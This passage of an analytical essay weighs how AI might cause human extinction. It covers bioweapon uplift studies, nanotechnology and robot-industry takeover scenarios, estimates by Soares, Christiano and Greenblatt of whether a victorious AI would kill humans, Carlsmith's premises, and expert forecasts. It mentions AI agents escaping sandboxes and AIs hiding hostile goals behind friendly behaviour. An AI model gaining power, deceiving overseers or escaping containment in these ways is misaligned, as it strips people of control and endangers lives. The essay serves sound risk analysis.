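People might use AI to make a biological weapon long before any AI could take over. Ng took this danger seriously but doubted in 2023 that AI would help much. His argument in *AI Doomsday Scenarios and How to Guard Against Them* uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much faster a whole job gets when part of it speeds up. If a tool makes a fraction f of the work s times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

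1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

Ng supposed, as an illustration, that AI helps with a step that takes 10% of the effort. Even if AI did that step instantly, the other 90% would remain, and the job would go only about 1.11 times as fast. If AI could remove 90% of the effort, the job would go 10 times as fast. Amdahl's law is therefore no reason for reassurance until somebody has measured how much of the effort AI can remove.

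A beginner may never finish at all, so speed is also the wrong measure for them. If a beginner has a 50% chance of managing each step of a five-step project, the chance of completing all five is about 3%. Perfect help with a single step raises it to only 6%, which is Ng's point in another form. But moderate help that brings every step to 90% raises it to 59%.

Researchers have since tried to measure this uplift, meaning how much an AI system adds to what a person could do without it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who could use large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) with novices who had only the internet. Both groups worked at computers on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to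 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets for which expert scores existed. Nearly 90% of the participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give.

Results in a real laboratory were different. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the largest public randomised trial of its kind, in which 153 novices attempted practical tasks over the summer of 2025. About 5% of those with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with nearly 7% of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, but it is evidence against a dramatic one.

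One explanation for the trial's result was tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire only through hands-on work. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the transcripts in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found another explanation, which was that the mid-2025 models had often given participants wrong advice. Models from 2026 were more accurate, so the trial is weaker evidence about current systems, although better advice will not teach manual skill.

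AI companies have taken precautions without being certain they are needed. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training to make such weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent that July. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that "could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). Scientists already have the manual skills that novices lack, so AI may help them more. Bettelheim and Owens (2026) stress in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* that safeguards are also hard to design for systems whose behaviour people cannot fully predict.

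This evidence concerns mass casualties, not extinction. An AI-assisted terrorist group might kill millions, which is reason enough for governments to act. To cause extinction, the group would also have to reach every community that had isolated itself, while its own members were dying and surviving governments were hunting them. Giving the group AI assistance does little to solve that problem. A bioweapon leads to extinction only if something that can't catch diseases, such as an AI system, then kills the survivors.

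### Yudkowsky's nanotechnology

In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky imagined a superintelligence that learns to design proteins, gets unsuspecting people to make some, and uses them to build microscopic machines that copy themselves. The machines would spread through the air worldwide and then kill everyone at the same moment, leaving no survivors to hunt. He called this a lower bound, because something far more intelligent than he is would presumably think of a better plan.

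The idea of machines that build things molecule by molecule comes from the engineer Eric Drexler, and chemists attacked it long before anyone connected it with AI. Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, argued from 2001 that a mechanical assembler would have "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers". Its manipulators would be made of atoms themselves, so they would be too bulky to control every atom in a reaction, and the atoms they picked up would bond to them. Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers, and that enzymes in living cells already put molecules together precisely. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water and cannot make the hard materials Drexler wanted.

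The physicist Richard Jones raised a different problem in his 2004 book *Soft Machines*. At that scale, surfaces stick together and constantly jostling molecules make every part bend and shake, so tiny versions of rigid gears would work badly. Living cells work because their soft parts exploit these effects. In 2006, a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what such manufacturing might achieve.

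Microscopic machines that copy themselves are possible, since bacteria do it. But in billions of years bacteria have not overrun the planet, because they run short of food and other organisms eat them. Yudkowsky's machines would have to outdo bacteria by a wide margin, and the AI would have to develop them with few experiments and without attracting attention. This pathway is hard to call concrete because it depends on technology that nobody knows how to build.

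### From intelligence to power

Two days after Coxon's resignation, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) complained in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that the people giving the warnings skip this stage of the argument. Even if machines were superintelligent, wanted to take over and could not simply be unplugged, he wrote, one would still have to explain how motive and intelligence together lead to "the complete annihilation of the human species". He had never seen anyone do it "with nuance and sophistication", and he thought that people who imagine a war between humans and machines know nothing about how wars work. Yudkowsky and Soares's book was the best attempt he knew of, but he found it weak on this point. The legal-affairs site Lawfare also lists whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity among the questions the book leaves open.

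In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish an AI's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its environment. Modern humans have nearly the same brains as prehistoric humans but far more power, because of tools, knowledge and institutions that took a very long time to build. An AI might likewise be extremely capable but have little power, if the people who deploy it limit what it can access, monitor it and keep the final decision on anything dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put much of the safety effort into preventing gains in capability from becoming gains in power.

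The two biology studies show the same gap on a small scale. AI made novices several times better at solving problems on a screen but did not measurably improve their laboratory work.

The best answer to Marcus, and to Narayanan and Kapoor, is a scenario in which the AI acquires robots and industry before it harms anyone. Competition would lead companies to put AI in charge of factories, mines and power stations, and armies to put it in charge of weapons, so it would not have to seize control. Once robots could do most of the work of making robots, their numbers could grow very fast. Ten million robots that doubled every year would become more than 10 billion in a decade. At that point the AI would have the physical control that RAND's list requires and would no longer need human maintainers. In a war, it would control the industry that people had stopped running themselves, and it could keep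 searching for survivors indefinitely.

No step here needs exotic science, and each owner has an ordinary commercial or military reason to go ahead. But the scenario is slow and visible, which gives people years to refuse. Amdahl's law also applies to robots. If they still depended on humans for one scarce component, such as advanced chips, growth could go no faster than humans supplied it. Narayanan and Kapoor would also argue that owners can keep control of machines they have paid for. The sandbox escapes of 2026 are some evidence against that view, because those agents gained access that nobody had meant to give them.

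This route would meet most of the conditions on RAND's list. It does not include the objective of causing extinction, and people who take the risk seriously disagree about whether an AI would need that objective.

### Would an AI in control kill everyone?

Soares thinks an AI's indifference would be enough to kill every human. On the podcast Clearer Thinking he said that if AIs do not care about us and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". In *But why would the AI kill us?* he argues that living things contain energy an AI could use, and that an AI which wanted more would eventually take the sun's output too, which would freeze the Earth. He adds that humans might build a second superintelligence that could rival the first, and that killing them would be easier than watching them forever. He compares humans to horses, whose numbers fell dramatically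 when cars replaced them, and says the remaining horses are alive because some people like them.

If Soares is right, RAND's team was wrong to say that extinction requires an actor who intends it. The team considered weapons in a world much like the present one. An AI economy that grew until its waste heat boiled the oceans would kill everyone, including people on remote islands, even if no actor intended it.

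Christiano replied under Soares's post that the argument leaves out how little an AI would give up by sparing humans. He guessed that killing them would gain it between a billionth and a trillionth of the resources it could eventually reach, because keeping the Earth habitable would delay its expansion by something like a month. Humanity spends a larger share of its income than that on many things it barely cares about; a trillionth would be roughly $100 a year. An AI that cared about humans even slightly might therefore let them live, and Christiano saw many ways a mind made and trained by humans could end up caring slightly.

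He still put the chance that a takeover would kill billions at about 50%. He thought the most likely cause was conflict among AIs. An AI with rivals could lose a war because of a delay of a few days, which would hardly matter to an AI without rivals. A weaker AI might also kill people because it had no safer way to win, and some AIs might have goals incompatible with human life, such as turning the Earth into a data centre.

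Soares answered that his post was about an AI with no concern for humans, and that giving an AI even a little of the right kind of concern is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. An AI that cared about "something kinda like humans" might replace them with a version it preferred. Christiano's calculation has another weakness. A billionth of the reachable universe could be a galaxy with a hundred billion stars. If an AI valued each extra star as much as the last, it would weigh the value of humans against the value of that galaxy, even if it owned a billion others. Needing only a small share of the universe protects humans only if the AI, like most people, cares less about each extra unit of wealth as it gets richer.

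Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thinks it about 85% likely that AIs in control would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive. His *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which he describes as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, suggests that the motive might be mild concern for humans or the prospect of trading with aliens who wanted humans kept alive. He allows a 20% chance that such a motive would not be enough, for instance if the AI was impatient or racing against others. That leaves about a 70% chance that humans survive the AIs' industrial expansion for this reason, though some might survive only in shelters on a ruined planet.

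After some adjustments he arrives at these chances of extinction, given that a takeover has happened:

| Cause | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| AI industry destroys the conditions for human life | about 15% |
| AIs actively want humans dead | about 4% |
| Killing everyone helps the AIs to win or keep power | about 5% |

Together these add up to roughly 25%. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, so the average death toll across all takeovers is around half of humanity.

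The conclusion depends almost entirely on Greenblatt's 85% estimate of the chance that AIs would care at least a little about people. A commenter who accepted the structure of the argument put that chance at no more than 10% to 15%. With 12% in place of 85%, the chance that AIs spare humanity because they care a little falls from about 70% to about 10%, and extinction becomes the usual result of a takeover. No experiment has settled which estimate is closer. Current models show some concern for people because companies train them to, but a takeover would be evidence that this training had partly failed. Greenblatt's estimate seems more reasonable in one respect, because it does not require the training to have failed completely.

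Greenblatt and Soares both say that whether an AI takeover would kill everyone hardly changes what they think people should do, since a takeover would be a disaster either way. But it greatly affects the chance of extinction. On Greenblatt's numbers, a 20% chance of takeover would mean a 5% chance of extinction. Axios quoted Christiano's warning that "most people could die", which is consistent with the even odds he gives to billions of deaths.

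## Must the mechanism be known in advance?

Yudkowsky offered his microscopic machines only as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, because he does not think anyone can identify the method it would actually use. He often explains this with chess. A beginner playing a grandmaster would have to be a grandmaster himself to predict the moves that will beat him, but he can still be almost certain that he will lose.

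Applied to AI, the argument runs as follows:

1. People build an AI that is far better than humans at making plans and carrying them out.
2. It wants something that is incompatible with humans staying in control, or staying alive.
3. It has enough means to act on what it wants.
4. Humans therefore lose, by moves they could not have predicted.

If this is right, asking for a detailed scenario is a poor test of the danger. Humans can prepare for any plan that someone can describe publicly, so the AI would choose a different one. Refuting specific scenarios would therefore show only that those scenarios would fail.

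### How far the chess comparison goes

Chess players really can forecast results without forecasting moves. The Elo system, which rates players by their past results, gives a player with a lead of D rating points an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 400 points gives about 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives about 0.99. The formula contains no information about openings or tactics. But it works because players have left a record of an enormous number of games, all with the same rules and the same aim. Nobody has a record of superintelligences playing against humanity, so nobody can work out D or check that the formula applies.

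Skill also matters unusually much in chess, because both sides start with equal forces and see the whole board. A master who starts without a queen and both rooks may well lose to a decent club player. In noughts and crosses, even a perfect player cannot beat a careful ten-year-old, because the game is too simple for extra skill to matter. The real world is far more complicated, which leaves more room for skill, but it also contains luck and hidden information that no amount of thinking can remove. An AI would also start with few resources, since humans own the factories, power stations and weapons. But companies and armies may hand over control of some of these by putting AI in charge of their machines.

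The chess comparison therefore supports expecting defeat without knowing the AI's weapon, but only if the AI is opposed to humans, well enough equipped, and vastly superior to humans and all the AIs that help them. Chess provides no evidence that an AI will ever meet those conditions. Yudkowsky and Soares argue separately that the AI's goals would conflict with those of humans. In *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call extinction by far the most likely result of a rush to build such an AI, though they add that they did not mean the book's title to express complete certainty.

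The chess argument is also limited to takeover, because it leaves open what a victorious AI would do with the people it has beaten. A case for extinction still needs a further argument, such as Soares's claim that the AI would use up what humans need to live.

### The burden of proof

Nello Cristianini, a professor of artificial intelligence, asked for a mechanism in the week the Center for AI Safety published its statement. In *If we’re going to label AI an “extinction risk”*, republished by the magazine Freethink, he wrote that extinction is "a very specific event which calls for very specific explanations". He had met many of the signatories and respected them, but said they had offered no tangible scenario. The Center's website listed eight kinds of risk. Cristianini could see how AI weapons might threaten the species, but not how the other seven would, and he thought those who claimed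 they would had the burden of explaining how. He also recalled that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was asked twice at a US Senate hearing for his worst case, and eventually answered that the industry might "cause significant harm to the world".

Cristianini is right that the burden of proof falls on those who warn of extinction. But the chess argument means they don't need a detailed plot, because evidence that AIs will be far superior, hostile and well equipped would do as much. He also complained that a generic sense of alarm leaves people with nothing to do. That is only partly true. A government can restrict what AI systems control, and researchers can look for goals that conflict with ours, without knowing which weapon an AI would choose. Other defences do depend on the weapon, since nobody can stockpile a vaccine against an unspecified threat.

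His demand is hardest to answer where he aimed it, at extinction, because the chess argument stops at defeat.

### Is the case unfalsifiable?

Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI, criticized Yudkowsky and Soares's book more harshly in a 2025 essay, objecting that the book has parables where it should have evidence. Mechanize considers a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligences and none that anyone can test on earlier systems. S.K., a user of the online forum LessWrong, reposted the essay with replies between the paragraphs.

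Mechanize points out that millions of people use AI every day and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that companies train their models to appear friendly, so friendly behaviour is weak evidence of the models' goals. Mechanize answers that one could say this of anybody. A colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison the staff, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

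S.K. responds that no existing model could take over the world or survive without people, so a hostile one would gain nothing by trying. This explains current models' good behaviour, but it also supports Mechanize's point, because both theories predict the same behaviour for as long as AI is weak. Telling them apart would require the kind of test that could expose a treacherous turn, one in which the model could gain something by misbehaving and does not know that anyone is watching. The charge of unfalsifiability is therefore a fair description of how Yudkowsky and Soares argue, but it applies less well to the claim that AIs will have conflicting goals.

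Mechanize also disputes their claim that humanity gets only one try because a superintelligence would succeed the first time it tried to kill everyone. It expects AIs to pass through a long middle stage in which they are about as powerful as Microsoft, which nobody could easily switch off but which could not conquer the world. People could watch AIs at that stage and correct what went wrong, much as LeCun expects gradual progress to allow. This works only if some of those AIs misbehave openly instead of waiting, and if the stage lasts long enough for people to act on what they see.

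Mechanize is less convincing when it says that the bad behaviour in the book's examples is human rather than alien. xAI's chatbot Grok once called itself "MechaHitler", and Mechanize notes that Hitler was a real person. S.K. replies that if AIs have human drives, aligning them may be no easier than stopping the Germans from embracing Nazism. People with ordinary human motives have committed genocide, and a superintelligence with the same motives could do more harm.

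### Vague and precise scenarios

In September 2026 Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, published *How would AI actually kill all humans?* on the website of the Australian Human Rights Institute. He lists five scenarios, roughly from vaguest to most precise, and thinks they also run from least to most probable. The vaguest is the chess argument, which Walsh calls an annoying catch-22. We would have to be superintelligent ourselves to predict what a superintelligence would do, so asking us to predict it is like asking the family dog to imagine thermonuclear war. Next is Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns everything, including people, into paperclips. Walsh doubts that the AI would get planning permission.

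The more precise scenarios in Free Press Journal's *Could AI Wipe Out Humanity?* include an engineered pandemic and a nuclear war that AI starts by breaking into command systems or feeding armies false intelligence.

At first sight Walsh's ranking breaks a basic rule of probability. For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A),

which can never be larger than P(A). "An AI causes a pandemic in 2031 with the help of a bribed technician" cannot be more probable than "an AI causes a pandemic". People often get this wrong. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1983 that a detailed description can strike people as likelier than a plain one that includes it. Readers of *AI 2027* or the Sable story should keep this in mind, because the details that make those stories vivid also make them less likely to come true exactly as written.

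But Walsh is comparing different stories, not adding details to one, and a precise story can easily be more probable than a vague one that does not include it. A burglary through the kitchen window on Tuesday is more likely than an invasion by unspecified aliens. If the vague scenario means that a superintelligence kills everyone by a method nobody has thought of, his ranking is consistent. It would be inconsistent only if the scenario meant "by any method at all", because that would include every pandemic a superintelligence might cause.

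The ranking also confuses the chance that something happens with the chance that it kills everyone. Nuclear war by miscalculation is a more familiar danger than a hostile superintelligence, and Walsh may be right that it is more likely. But RAND's team considered it the route least able to cause extinction.

A person can also find every scenario improbable and still consider the overall danger serious. Suppose there are ten routes to extinction, each with a 2% chance. If they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. The routes to an AI catastrophe are not independent, though, because most of them need the same thing to go wrong first. Suppose all ten require a hostile superintelligence, which has a 10% chance of existing, and each would then have an independent 20% chance of succeeding. Each route still has a 2% chance overall, but the chance that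 at least one happens is only about 9%, and no number of extra routes could raise it above 10%. Thinking of more ways the AI could kill people therefore matters much less than finding out whether a hostile superintelligence will exist.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith took that approach in "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?", a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy. He spelled out the premises without specifying a weapon. His report concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, engineering and persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand their situation well enough to see what they could gain from power. He estimated the following probabilities by 2070, each assuming that everything above it in the table is true.

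| Premise | Estimate | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a reasonable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
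| Their power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith therefore put the risk at about 5%, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%. His figures cover only catastrophes that involve AIs seeking power on their own account, so they leave out deliberate misuse and other causes.

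The table helps show where people disagree. LeCun would probably accept the premise about incentives but reject the claim that safe systems are much harder to build. Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute the step from damage to disempowerment. The premises about feasibility and incentives look much stronger today than they did in 2021, when AI agents could do very little. If Carlsmith treated both as certain and his other estimates stayed the same, his risk estimate would be just under 10%.

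Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers for their own estimates, which ranged from 0.00002%, from the philosopher David Thorstad, to above 77%, from Soares. Thorstad thought Carlsmith had given far too little reason to expect AIs to seek power on such a scale. Soares objected to the argument's structure, because people given a long list of premises tend to express modest doubt about each one, and the doubts multiply. Six premises at 90% each give a total of 53%, while six at 50% give less than 2%. People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true. If AIs had already done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, we would have learned that alignment was hard and that safeguards had failed, and a 40% chance of things getting much worse might then seem too low. But the same events would also frighten governments into acting, which would reduce the risk.

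The essay *on thinking about ai risks concretely* largely accepts the complaint that multiplying conditional probabilities shows that a catastrophe is conceivable but gives little guidance on what to do about it. It calls for a discussion of how AIs would specifically kill people, which is reasonable to ask of anyone planning a defence. But Carlsmith's premises also give some guidance, since they separate building safer systems from containing unsafe ones.

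Carlsmith estimates the chance of existential catastrophe, which does not require anyone to die. To estimate the chance of extinction, one would multiply his figure by the chance that an AI takeover kills everyone. If that chance is about 25%, as Greenblatt estimates, Carlsmith's original estimates would give a chance of extinction of a little over 1%.

### What forecasts add

If nobody can say how AI would cause extinction, one could still ask good forecasters how likely it is. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in 2022 with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants included 89 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record at predicting world events, and 80 experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, and finally in mixed teams. The organisers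 paid prizes for accuracy and for persuasive arguments.

The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was about 0.4%, and the AI experts' was 3%. The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people survived, which is close to the threshold RAND's team used. For a catastrophe in which AI killed at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were about 2% and 12%, so both groups thought most such disasters would not cause extinction.

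Months of argument barely brought the two groups closer together. Participants complained afterwards that many people had not joined the discussions and that there were too many questions to give each one enough attention. Even so, intelligent people with money at stake heard each other's reasons and mostly kept their own opinions.

In 2025 the institute checked the forecasts whose deadlines had passed. Superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall, and accuracy had no clear relation to how much long-term risk a person saw. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils, by the end of 2025. Experts had given 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold standard that July. This is a good reason to distrust low estimates of extinction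 risk that assume slow AI progress, but not those based on the difficulty of killing every human. We can't tell from the medians how many forecasters gave low estimates because of that difficulty.

Surveys of AI researchers give higher figures, but for a broader outcome. Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) describes a survey of 1,580 researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research organisation, ran in 2024. More than half of them gave at least a 10% chance to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In the 2023 survey, which Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and others report, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was worded. For one version of the question, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, so a minority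 with very high estimates pulled the mean up.

The question covers either extinction or disempowerment, so each answer is only an upper limit on the respondent's estimate for extinction alone. Readers often miss this. Even *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which warns that people mean different things by "doom", reports a mean answer of 14.4% from the 2023 survey as an "extinction risk".

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports an objection from Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, that questions framed in this way promote the idea that AI is an existential threat. Grace answers several such worries in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Only 15% of the researchers she contacted took part in 2023, but the invitation did not mention risk, and 95% of those who began the survey finished it. Respondents who had thought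 little or not at all about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median of 5% as everyone else.

That last result is good evidence that worried researchers did not distort the survey by volunteering in large numbers. It also makes the 5% less informative, because people who have hardly considered a question are unlikely to have a mechanism in mind. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would seek the same intermediate goals, such as survival. The least worried experts knew least about such ideas. Results also depend heavily on who is asked. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people attending a Harvard discussion of the subject put the risk at around 50% beforehand. Grace treats the researchers'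 numbers as rough estimates and thinks they are mainly useful for disproving the common claim that nobody who works on AI is worried.

Governments have had to deal with the subject while experts disagree about it. The second International AI Safety Report, written by more than 100 experts under Bengio's chairmanship, was published in February 2026. It discusses loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. The report neither chooses a mechanism nor gives a probability. It says some experts find such scenarios implausible, while others take them seriously, partly because the harm could be as great as extinction. It then examines whether AI systems have the necessary abilities, whether they are disposed to use them against the people in charge, and whether they are deployed where they could do so. The report,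 which came out five months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, concluded that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities for a loss of control but were improving at relevant ones, such as working autonomously.
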